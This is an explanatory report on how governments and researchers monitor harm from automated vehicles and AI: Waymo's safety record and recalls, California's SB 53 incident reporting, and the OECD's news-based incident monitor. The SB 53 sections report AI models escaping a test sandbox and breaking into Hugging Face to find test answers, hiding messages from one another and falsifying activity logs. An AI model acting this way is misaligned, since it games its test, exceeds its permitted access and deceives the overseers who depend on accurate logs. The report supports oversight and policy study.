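Injury crashes can show whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers much sooner than fatal crashes can, because they are far more common. Suppose human drivers in a city had 3 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a company whose vehicles drove 5 million miles there would be expected to have 15. If it had only 5, chance would be a poor explanation, since drivers with the human crash rate would have 5 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time.

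Some problems need a measure of exposure other than miles. Waymo's cars had 19 school-bus violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but these counts can't show which city had the worse problem without the number of stopped buses the cars met in each. Human drivers break this rule too, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident in Austin.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

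Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the latest results. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Chance can't explain much of the difference over that many miles, so the serious objections are about how Waymo makes the comparison.

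Robotaxis drive mainly on city streets in places the company has chosen, often with good weather. A national average crash rate would be a poor baseline because it includes country roads and icy winters. In earlier versions of the analysis, Waymo used crash rates from the cities where it operates and adjusted them for the areas where its cars drove most. This corrects for much of the mismatch, but not for every difference in weather, time of day or type of trip. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in late 2025, so its long record on city streets is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive at freeway speeds.

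The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars without automatic braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to meet. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the average is probably still the better standard, since that is roughly the driving they would replace. Waymo also adds an estimate of human crashes that nobody reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report minor crashes that other drivers often don't, but it raises the human crash rate and so increases Waymo's advantage.

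Finally, this is Waymo's analysis of its own product. Outsiders can count the crashes in NHTSA's files themselves, but they must rely on Waymo for most of the mileage data. The insurer Swiss Re provided a partial check in 2024. Its study covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, but Waymo employees co-wrote it.

None of these objections seems large enough to erase an 82% gap. But an average over all driving can look excellent even if the cars handle one uncommon situation badly, and the next problems arose in such situations.

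### Closed freeways in Phoenix and San Francisco

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones marking off lanes where crews were working, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

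The Phoenix cases suggested that the software had poor information about planned closures. The California cases showed that it could also fail to recognise a construction zone in front of it, or give more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

As with the school buses, the order required a report only if a car hit something. Waymo could compare the two cities because it owned all the cars and their data. An official in either state who saw only local events would have found it harder to tell a mapping problem from a software fault.

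On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zones. It also paused freeway driving in other states.

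The DMV acted on repeated near misses without waiting for a crash. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the November events came after earlier restrictions and corrective action over the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Unlike the federal recall, the ban kept the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a new remedy. The cars could still drive on city streets.

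On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet.

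### A problem shared by several companies

Other weaknesses appear only when someone compares companies. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, told all developers to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of police cars, fire engines and ambulances. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the department said that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

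The order does not require companies to report blocking a fire engine either, because that is not a crash. Each company may know about only a few such incidents and treat them as separate faults, but a federal agency that hears from several cities can recognise a weakness across the industry. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, planned to meet the developers together about the problem.

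Morrison also wants to set tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road and to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends. According to the rulemaking notice published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be objective and repeatable, and NHTSA will choose measures "to predict and to track safety outcomes". If those measures include miles driven and encounters with things like stopped school buses, NHTSA could calculate for every company the rates that Waymo now calculates for itself. The agency is also removing older rules that assume a human driver, such as the requirement for a brake pedal, so that more of these vehicles can reach the road.

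## California: incident reports from frontier AI developers

Near misses at AI developers happen inside company networks, where California's officials can't see them, so the state relies on the companies to report them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful general models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From January 2027, Cal OES must combine what it learns into a yearly summary for the governor and the Legislature.

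The law followed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know and others check it.

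They argue for reporting adverse events because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every bad outcome. As more people use AI models, officials need to know what harm the models do in practice. Officials may then be able to act with powers they already have. For example, a medical device regulator that learned an AI tool had missed tumours would not need a new AI law to investigate it. Looking for such powers would also show officials where they have none. Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to choose each threshold to suit its purpose, and to replace the measure it uses if that measure stops working.

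### Which companies and models

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and must report incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of the risks from their own use of their models to the state.

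The law encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold, however capable they are. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fall below it.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. Under the law, the definitions should be simple, verifiable by outsiders, and clear enough for a company to know before training whether they will apply. A compute threshold meets those aims better than capability tests do. The review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which has caused more problems so far.

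### What counts as an incident

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

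A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

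If the tumour-detection tool ran on a frontier model and missed tumours in a thousand patients, the model's developer would almost certainly not have to report it, because an ordinary mistake fits none of the four categories. California therefore collects little of the everyday evidence that Bommasani and colleagues wanted. Only the fourth category can cover a near miss.

### One report from start to finish

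Suppose that on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a frontier model working on the company's own software has falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing. The company's lawyers decide that this fits the fourth category. The report then goes through four steps:

1. The company has 15 days from the discovery, until 16 March, to file a report with Cal OES. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
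2. The report has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may send a correction later but does not have to, whereas NHTSA requires carmakers to update their reports of serious crashes.
3. Cal OES reviews the report. It or the attorney general may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law.
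4. The incident should appear in the yearly summary for January 2028, anonymised and combined with any others.

Few companies train models this large, so even a breakdown by type of incident might reveal who was involved. Cal OES therefore has a reason to keep the summary vague.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A company could presumably do so too if a model had broken into its systems. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

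The law creates several other channels as well.

| Information | Who provides it, and when | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Frontier developers, within 15 days; members of the public at any time | Cal OES, and officials who receive it from Cal OES or the attorney general |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Cal OES staff who need to know |
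| Transparency report on a new model | Frontier developers, by the time of release | Everyone |
| Warning from an employee | Safety staff with reasonable cause to suspect a serious danger or a violation | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

The summaries of internal risk could be the most useful of these for landscape monitoring, because they arrive regularly and do not depend on anyone being harmed. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work (Fortune, 2026). Reaching a threshold is not an incident, so the state would most naturally learn of it from a summary.

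However, the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without saying what an assessment must include, so two companies' summaries may not be comparable. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that requiring companies to report their assessments without setting a minimum standard gives them a reason to do fewer or worse ones. California partly guards against this by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must cover internal use. Arnold and Llerena also object to state laws that limit the sharing of these summaries, since they may contain the information most relevant to national security. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' warnings, but it does not say whether they can share the summaries.

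### The summer of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

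In July, Arnold and Llerena compared the OpenAI case with the legal definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe, and no such harm had occurred. The remaining category, deception, has several parts.

The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported much stronger evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, the groups found that agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs.

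The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether the models would deceive its staff.

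The hardest part to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought an incident with limited damage and no injuries was far less serious than the mass harm described in the statute. But the models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, and the statute associates both kinds of conduct with catastrophe. After the August findings, OpenAI's incident arguably met the definition. Much less is public about what the Anthropic and Meta models did, so it is harder to judge whether those incidents met it too.

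California took the opposite view. At a hearing on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reported in September that the law had not covered the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

No public record shows that any of the three companies filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not specify which. Reports are confidential and Cal OES's reporting page gives no count of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has received any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

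The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a report under the law, but the disclosure was incomplete. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to investigate, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to another incident in May that the company had not disclosed.

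### A million dollars per violation

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, publishes a misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

For comparison, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations of NHTSA's crash-reporting order is about $139 million. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than fines did, which suggests that fines are not the most powerful threat. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to take a model out of service.

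Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might also have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could spot that omission because the law requires developers to publish summaries of such assessments, but they would find it much harder to notice a missing incident report.

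### Can so few reports show a trend?

The main objection to SB 53 as a form of landscape monitoring is that its high threshold will produce too few reports to show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose Cal OES counts one incident in one year and three in the next. If the underlying rate has not changed and the incidents are independent, each of the four is equally likely to fall in either year. The probability that at least three fall in the second year is

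P = (4 + 1) / 2^4 = 5/16, or about 31%

- 4 is the number of ways in which exactly three of the incidents can fall in the second year.
- 1 is the only way in which all four can.
- 2^4, or 16, is the number of ways to divide four incidents between two years.

A rise from one to three is therefore weak evidence of change. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of a rise as large as 10 to 30 would be only about 0.1%.

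Even with a larger count, nobody could calculate an incident rate, because the law does not require developers to report how many AI agents they run or for how long.

A count of zero would be no easier to interpret. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If Cal OES judges the other incidents as it judged OpenAI's, its first yearly summary could include none of them.

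Supporters of incident reporting can reply that one report is enough to warn of a new kind of failure. In the summer of 2026, for example, three companies disclosed within about three weeks that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These disclosures pointed to a weakness shared by several developers, even without a statistical trend. But the companies disclosed these incidents voluntarily, and under SB 53's present threshold officials might have received no reports to compare. The reply is a good argument for collecting reports and also for lowering the threshold.

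### How low should the threshold go?

OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that deceived its developer without reaching anyone else's systems, so the state would still need the existing deception category.

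Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events likely to change what officials believe about the risks. These include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. They also want reports to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there were earlier warnings. Under their proposal, regulators could adjust the categories of reportable events and investigate after a serious one.

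A broader duty would cost companies more and could overwhelm officials with minor cases. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. When a company is still dealing with a problem, they suggest a short notice followed by a full account. That seems workable, since the current report requires little more than a date and a paragraph. But companies could still avoid reports by looking less hard for incidents, unless the state also set minimum standards for monitoring.

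The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed the law in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law's main strength as generating evidence while leaving companies some freedom in how they manage risks. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Evidence from companies, checked by public bodies, is meant to make that choice easier.

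The review calls the law "a critical first step" and predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more serious. It recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also identifies early decisions that will shape the law for years, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

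The review was not entirely independent of the policy. Scott Singer, the review's lead writer, was also one of the two lead writers of the 2025 expert report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the review, co-led that report. The review's claim that the law generates evidence describes the law's design better than its results, because the state has yet to publish any findings from incident reports.

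### New York's shorter deadline

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |
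| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law |
| Office | Cal OES, an emergency agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers |

A 72-hour deadline gives officials a better chance to warn other companies while a problem is still spreading, though the first report may contain more mistakes. Which office receives the reports could matter more in the long run. A financial regulator is used to supervising the same companies year after year, which is closer to landscape monitoring than an emergency agency's usual work of responding to sudden disasters.

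According to Arnold and Llerena, however, all three states define a critical safety incident identically. An event outside California's definition is therefore also outside New York's and does not trigger the shorter deadline. Several states may count the same qualifying incident, and readers of their anonymised summaries would not know that it was the same one. NHTSA avoids this problem by giving reports of the same crash a shared code.

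Cal OES can reduce duplicate reporting by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. That rule would not have to require reports to California, so the state's yearly summary might omit incidents at companies that follow it.

### What the governor's advisers proposed

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published the recommendations two months later. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing from training onwards, and let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

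Independent testing would let officials check whether developers were leaving incidents out of their reports. Two recent California laws prepare for such testing by setting up a scheme for approved verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

The recommendations are not yet law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. Without such a vote, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so the first two yearly summaries would use today's definition of an incident.

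## The OECD's monitor of AI incidents in the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news stories. The monitor covers every kind of AI in any country and doesn't depend on reports from companies. Anyone can read it, whereas California keeps its incident reports confidential. As of early December 2026, it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

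### From a news story to an entry

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software does nearly all the monitor's work. Suppose several newspapers report that a hospital's AI tool missed tumours and that patients started treatment too late.

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups the stories into one event and tags it as being about AI. The OECD receives about 1,000 such events a day.
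2. A small language model reads a summary of the event and discards it if it seems unrelated to harm from AI. A larger model then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, using its text, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles by different, highly ranked news outlets.
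5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old, so a story about a missed tumour could appear in the monitor within a week. The OECD does not check the news stories themselves.

### Incidents, hazards and warnings

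Under definitions that the OECD published in May 2024, an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
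- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard only has to be something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Neither definition sets a minimum severity. In September 2026, for example, the monitor recorded an incident in Bengaluru, India, where an AI traffic camera mistook a guitar bag on a man's back for a passenger without a helmet. He received a fine of 500 rupees.

The word "plausibly" makes the definition of a hazard much broader. Of the 17 entries at the top of the list in early December, 11 were hazards, including warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and an investor in Anthropic. These entries show that prominent people are worried, but they don't involve any system that nearly failed. Hazards are less common in the monitor as a whole. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 14,530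 entries in the spring, of which 37% were hazards.

The labels are also inconsistent. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. He lost nothing, but the monitor labeled the case an incident. Readers can catch such cases because each entry includes an AI-written explanation of its label.

### One story, several entries

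An entry in the monitor can cover part of an event or many events. On 4 December, the monitor had two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price, which came from fears that AI would break its encryption. In late September, five entries in two days covered overlapping news about misbehaving AI agents, mostly OpenAI's. According to the OECD, one of those five covered "tens of thousands" of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

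Late coverage causes more duplicates, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. The monitor lists what seems to be the same breach as one incident in late September, when Australian senators summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and as another on 10 November, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator.

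The list grew by about 25 entries a day between late September and early December 2026. In 2025 it grew by about 11 a day, based on the monthly average in the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Some of the growth may come from the OECD relabelling older events with its current method.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers to send in articles, is much smaller and more selective.

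| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds events | Software, through a news service | Volunteers and editors |
| Who decides what to include | Language models | Human editors |
| What qualifies | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Alleged harm or near harm |
| Recent growth | About 25 entries a day in autumn 2026 | 148 entries from May to July 2026, or fewer than two a day |
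| Main weakness as a count | Duplicates and general warnings | Depends on what a few people read |

The growth figure for the volunteer database comes from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors had simply come across an article and passed it on.

Human editors produce cleaner entries, but their choices also affect the count. In its spring update, the AI Incident Database (2026) reported that its editors had searched Balkan news intensively for incidents they had missed. Any resulting rise in recorded Balkan incidents would reflect the extra searching, not an increase in incidents.

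### Use, danger and publicity

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

R = U × h × s

- R is the number of reported incidents.
- U is the amount of use.
- h is the number of incidents per unit of use, which is the measure of danger.
- s is the share of incidents that somebody reports.

Suppose reports double while use triples. The change in danger then depends entirely on the share reported.

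| Share of incidents reported | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
| Doubles | Fall by two thirds |
| Stays the same | Fall by a third |
| Falls by a third | Stay the same |
| Halves | Rise by a third |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, dividing the number of reports by the amount of use makes AI look safer than it is.

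Small changes in reporting can also combine to change the incident count a lot. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each stage got through it, 1.6% of all incidents would end up in the database. If 60% got through each stage, 4.7% would end up there, so the count would triple without any change in actual harm.

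The OECD adjusts for growing media interest in AI by dividing the number of incidents by the volume of AI news. In a January 2026 talk, the OECD (2026) team reported that incidents were rising but this ratio was stable. By December the monitor's front page showed that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The adjustment is sensible, but the ratio doesn't measure danger, because a month full of product launches would lower it even if AI had hurt just as many people.

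The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, finding that some shares are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, if another theme grows faster. TIME reported that malicious uses of AI, such as scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold in incident reports since 2022, while reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025. That fall may mean that discrimination became rarer or that editors stopped treating it as news.

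### Estimating harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues, including Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, propose a way to use public data to separate how dangerous AI is from how much it is used. An analyst first asks a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two successive periods.

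Official figures are the best evidence, followed by combinations of partial sources and then ranges from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst makes no estimate. News databases mainly provide a minimum estimate, since the true harm is unlikely to be lower than what journalists have documented. The two trends together determine which of four labels applies.

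| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to their estimates of how many Americans use chatbots each week, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

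The figures for the share of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. These tests implied a share of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after a new model came out, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost ten times as many |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | Three times as many |
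| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses as a share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, each conversation became much safer, but total harm still grew because so many more people were using chatbots. The label is therefore "mitigating", which could easily mislead a reader who didn't also see the totals. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

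To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. This gave weights of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating", and 32% to "unclassifiable". These weights are cautious because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever a trend's direction is in doubt. By the paper's formulas, harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of the simulations.

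The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so they may not have improved in the same way. But even if a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall share of harmful responses would be about 42%, still well below 60%.

The method works better with compulsory reports. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to automated vehicles, using NHTSA's crash files and mileage estimates, and found that incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Their analysis gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. However, it does not adjust for NHTSA's looser reporting rules of June 2025, so part of the decline may be due to a smaller share of incidents being reported.

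Three other questions, about AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies, wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes, had no answer. There is no good measure of exposure because criminals don't report how many people they tried to cheat. Victims often don't report what happened either. In older American surveys that the paper cites, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

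### Who monitors and who reports

Better figures would have to come from the people closest to the systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how companies, regulators and public databases handle incidents. Companies do most of the monitoring. They screen what users type and what models produce, then search the logs for anything the live filters missed.

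Automated monitors are not enough on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Their own review of published policies from 11 AI developers found that only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. The developers may do more in private, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse their internal records.

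Reporting is voluntary outside the compulsory schemes, and Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report incidents. For example, a patient whose tumour was missed may not know that software analysed the scan.

Records from different sources are also hard to combine, because some definitions of an incident include near misses while others require actual harm. There is no agreed rule on whether one faulty model failing in 50 hospitals counts as one incident or 50. The European Commission's draft form collects a product's identification number and software version, while the OECD's collects more about how people were using the system and how independently it could act.

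The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, offers countries a common way to describe incidents and leaves each country to decide how to respond. The OECD began with 88 possible criteria, drawn partly from its monitor, its product recalls portal and the AI Incident Database, and reduced them to 29. Governments don't have to adopt the framework, but seven criteria are mandatory for anyone who uses it, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the AI system's connection to the harm.

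Sidhu and colleagues suggest a form that marks each fact as known, estimated or unknown and includes a number linking the first report of an incident to later ones. The number would prevent duplication like that which the Australian breach seems to have caused, but it wouldn't help with news articles, which carry no incident numbers.

### What reaches the news

Journalists are good at finding harm that is sudden, strange and easy to blame on AI, especially if the victim is willing to talk. The monitor picks up these cases quickly and can connect stories that no national authority would. Over about four weeks in November and December 2026, it recorded fake AI influencers selling non-existent goods in Serbia, imitation WhatsApp messages in Türkiye, the attempted romance scam in Taiwan and voice-cloning fraud in Brazil. Together, these cases suggest that criminals in many places have adopted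 similar tools, a pattern that police in each country might see only as a local crime wave.

Harm that builds up slowly is much less likely to appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, from the OECD's monitor and two other databases. The paper warns that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. Every account in the data came from an adult or an organisation, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than a child.

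Failures that organisations handle privately leave even less evidence. If a hospital noticed that its tumour tool had become less accurate and quietly replaced it, there would be no article for the monitor to find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 entries from three databases to study how organisations respond to incidents, but it could include only responses that had become public. It therefore probably misses successful repairs more often than lawsuits and scandals.

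Language and money also affect which incidents get reported. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The OECD's automatic search finds stories from countries such as Bulgaria, Viet Nam and South Korea, so it is less limited to English than a database that relies on what volunteers read, but it still misses incidents that no local newspaper has covered.

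### How governments use it

The OECD wants governments to use its incident data to identify high-risk systems and understand new risks. There seems to be no public example of a government making a particular decision because of the monitor's figures. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed only five government staff, who were interested in better incident data. The staff said that even a minimum count would help with risk assessments and with explaining risks to other departments, but they were describing what they would like to have.

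The definitions may have had more influence than the counts. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built on the OECD's definition when they proposed compulsory reporting. The EU's AI Act lists similar harms in its definition of a serious incident, but sets higher thresholds.

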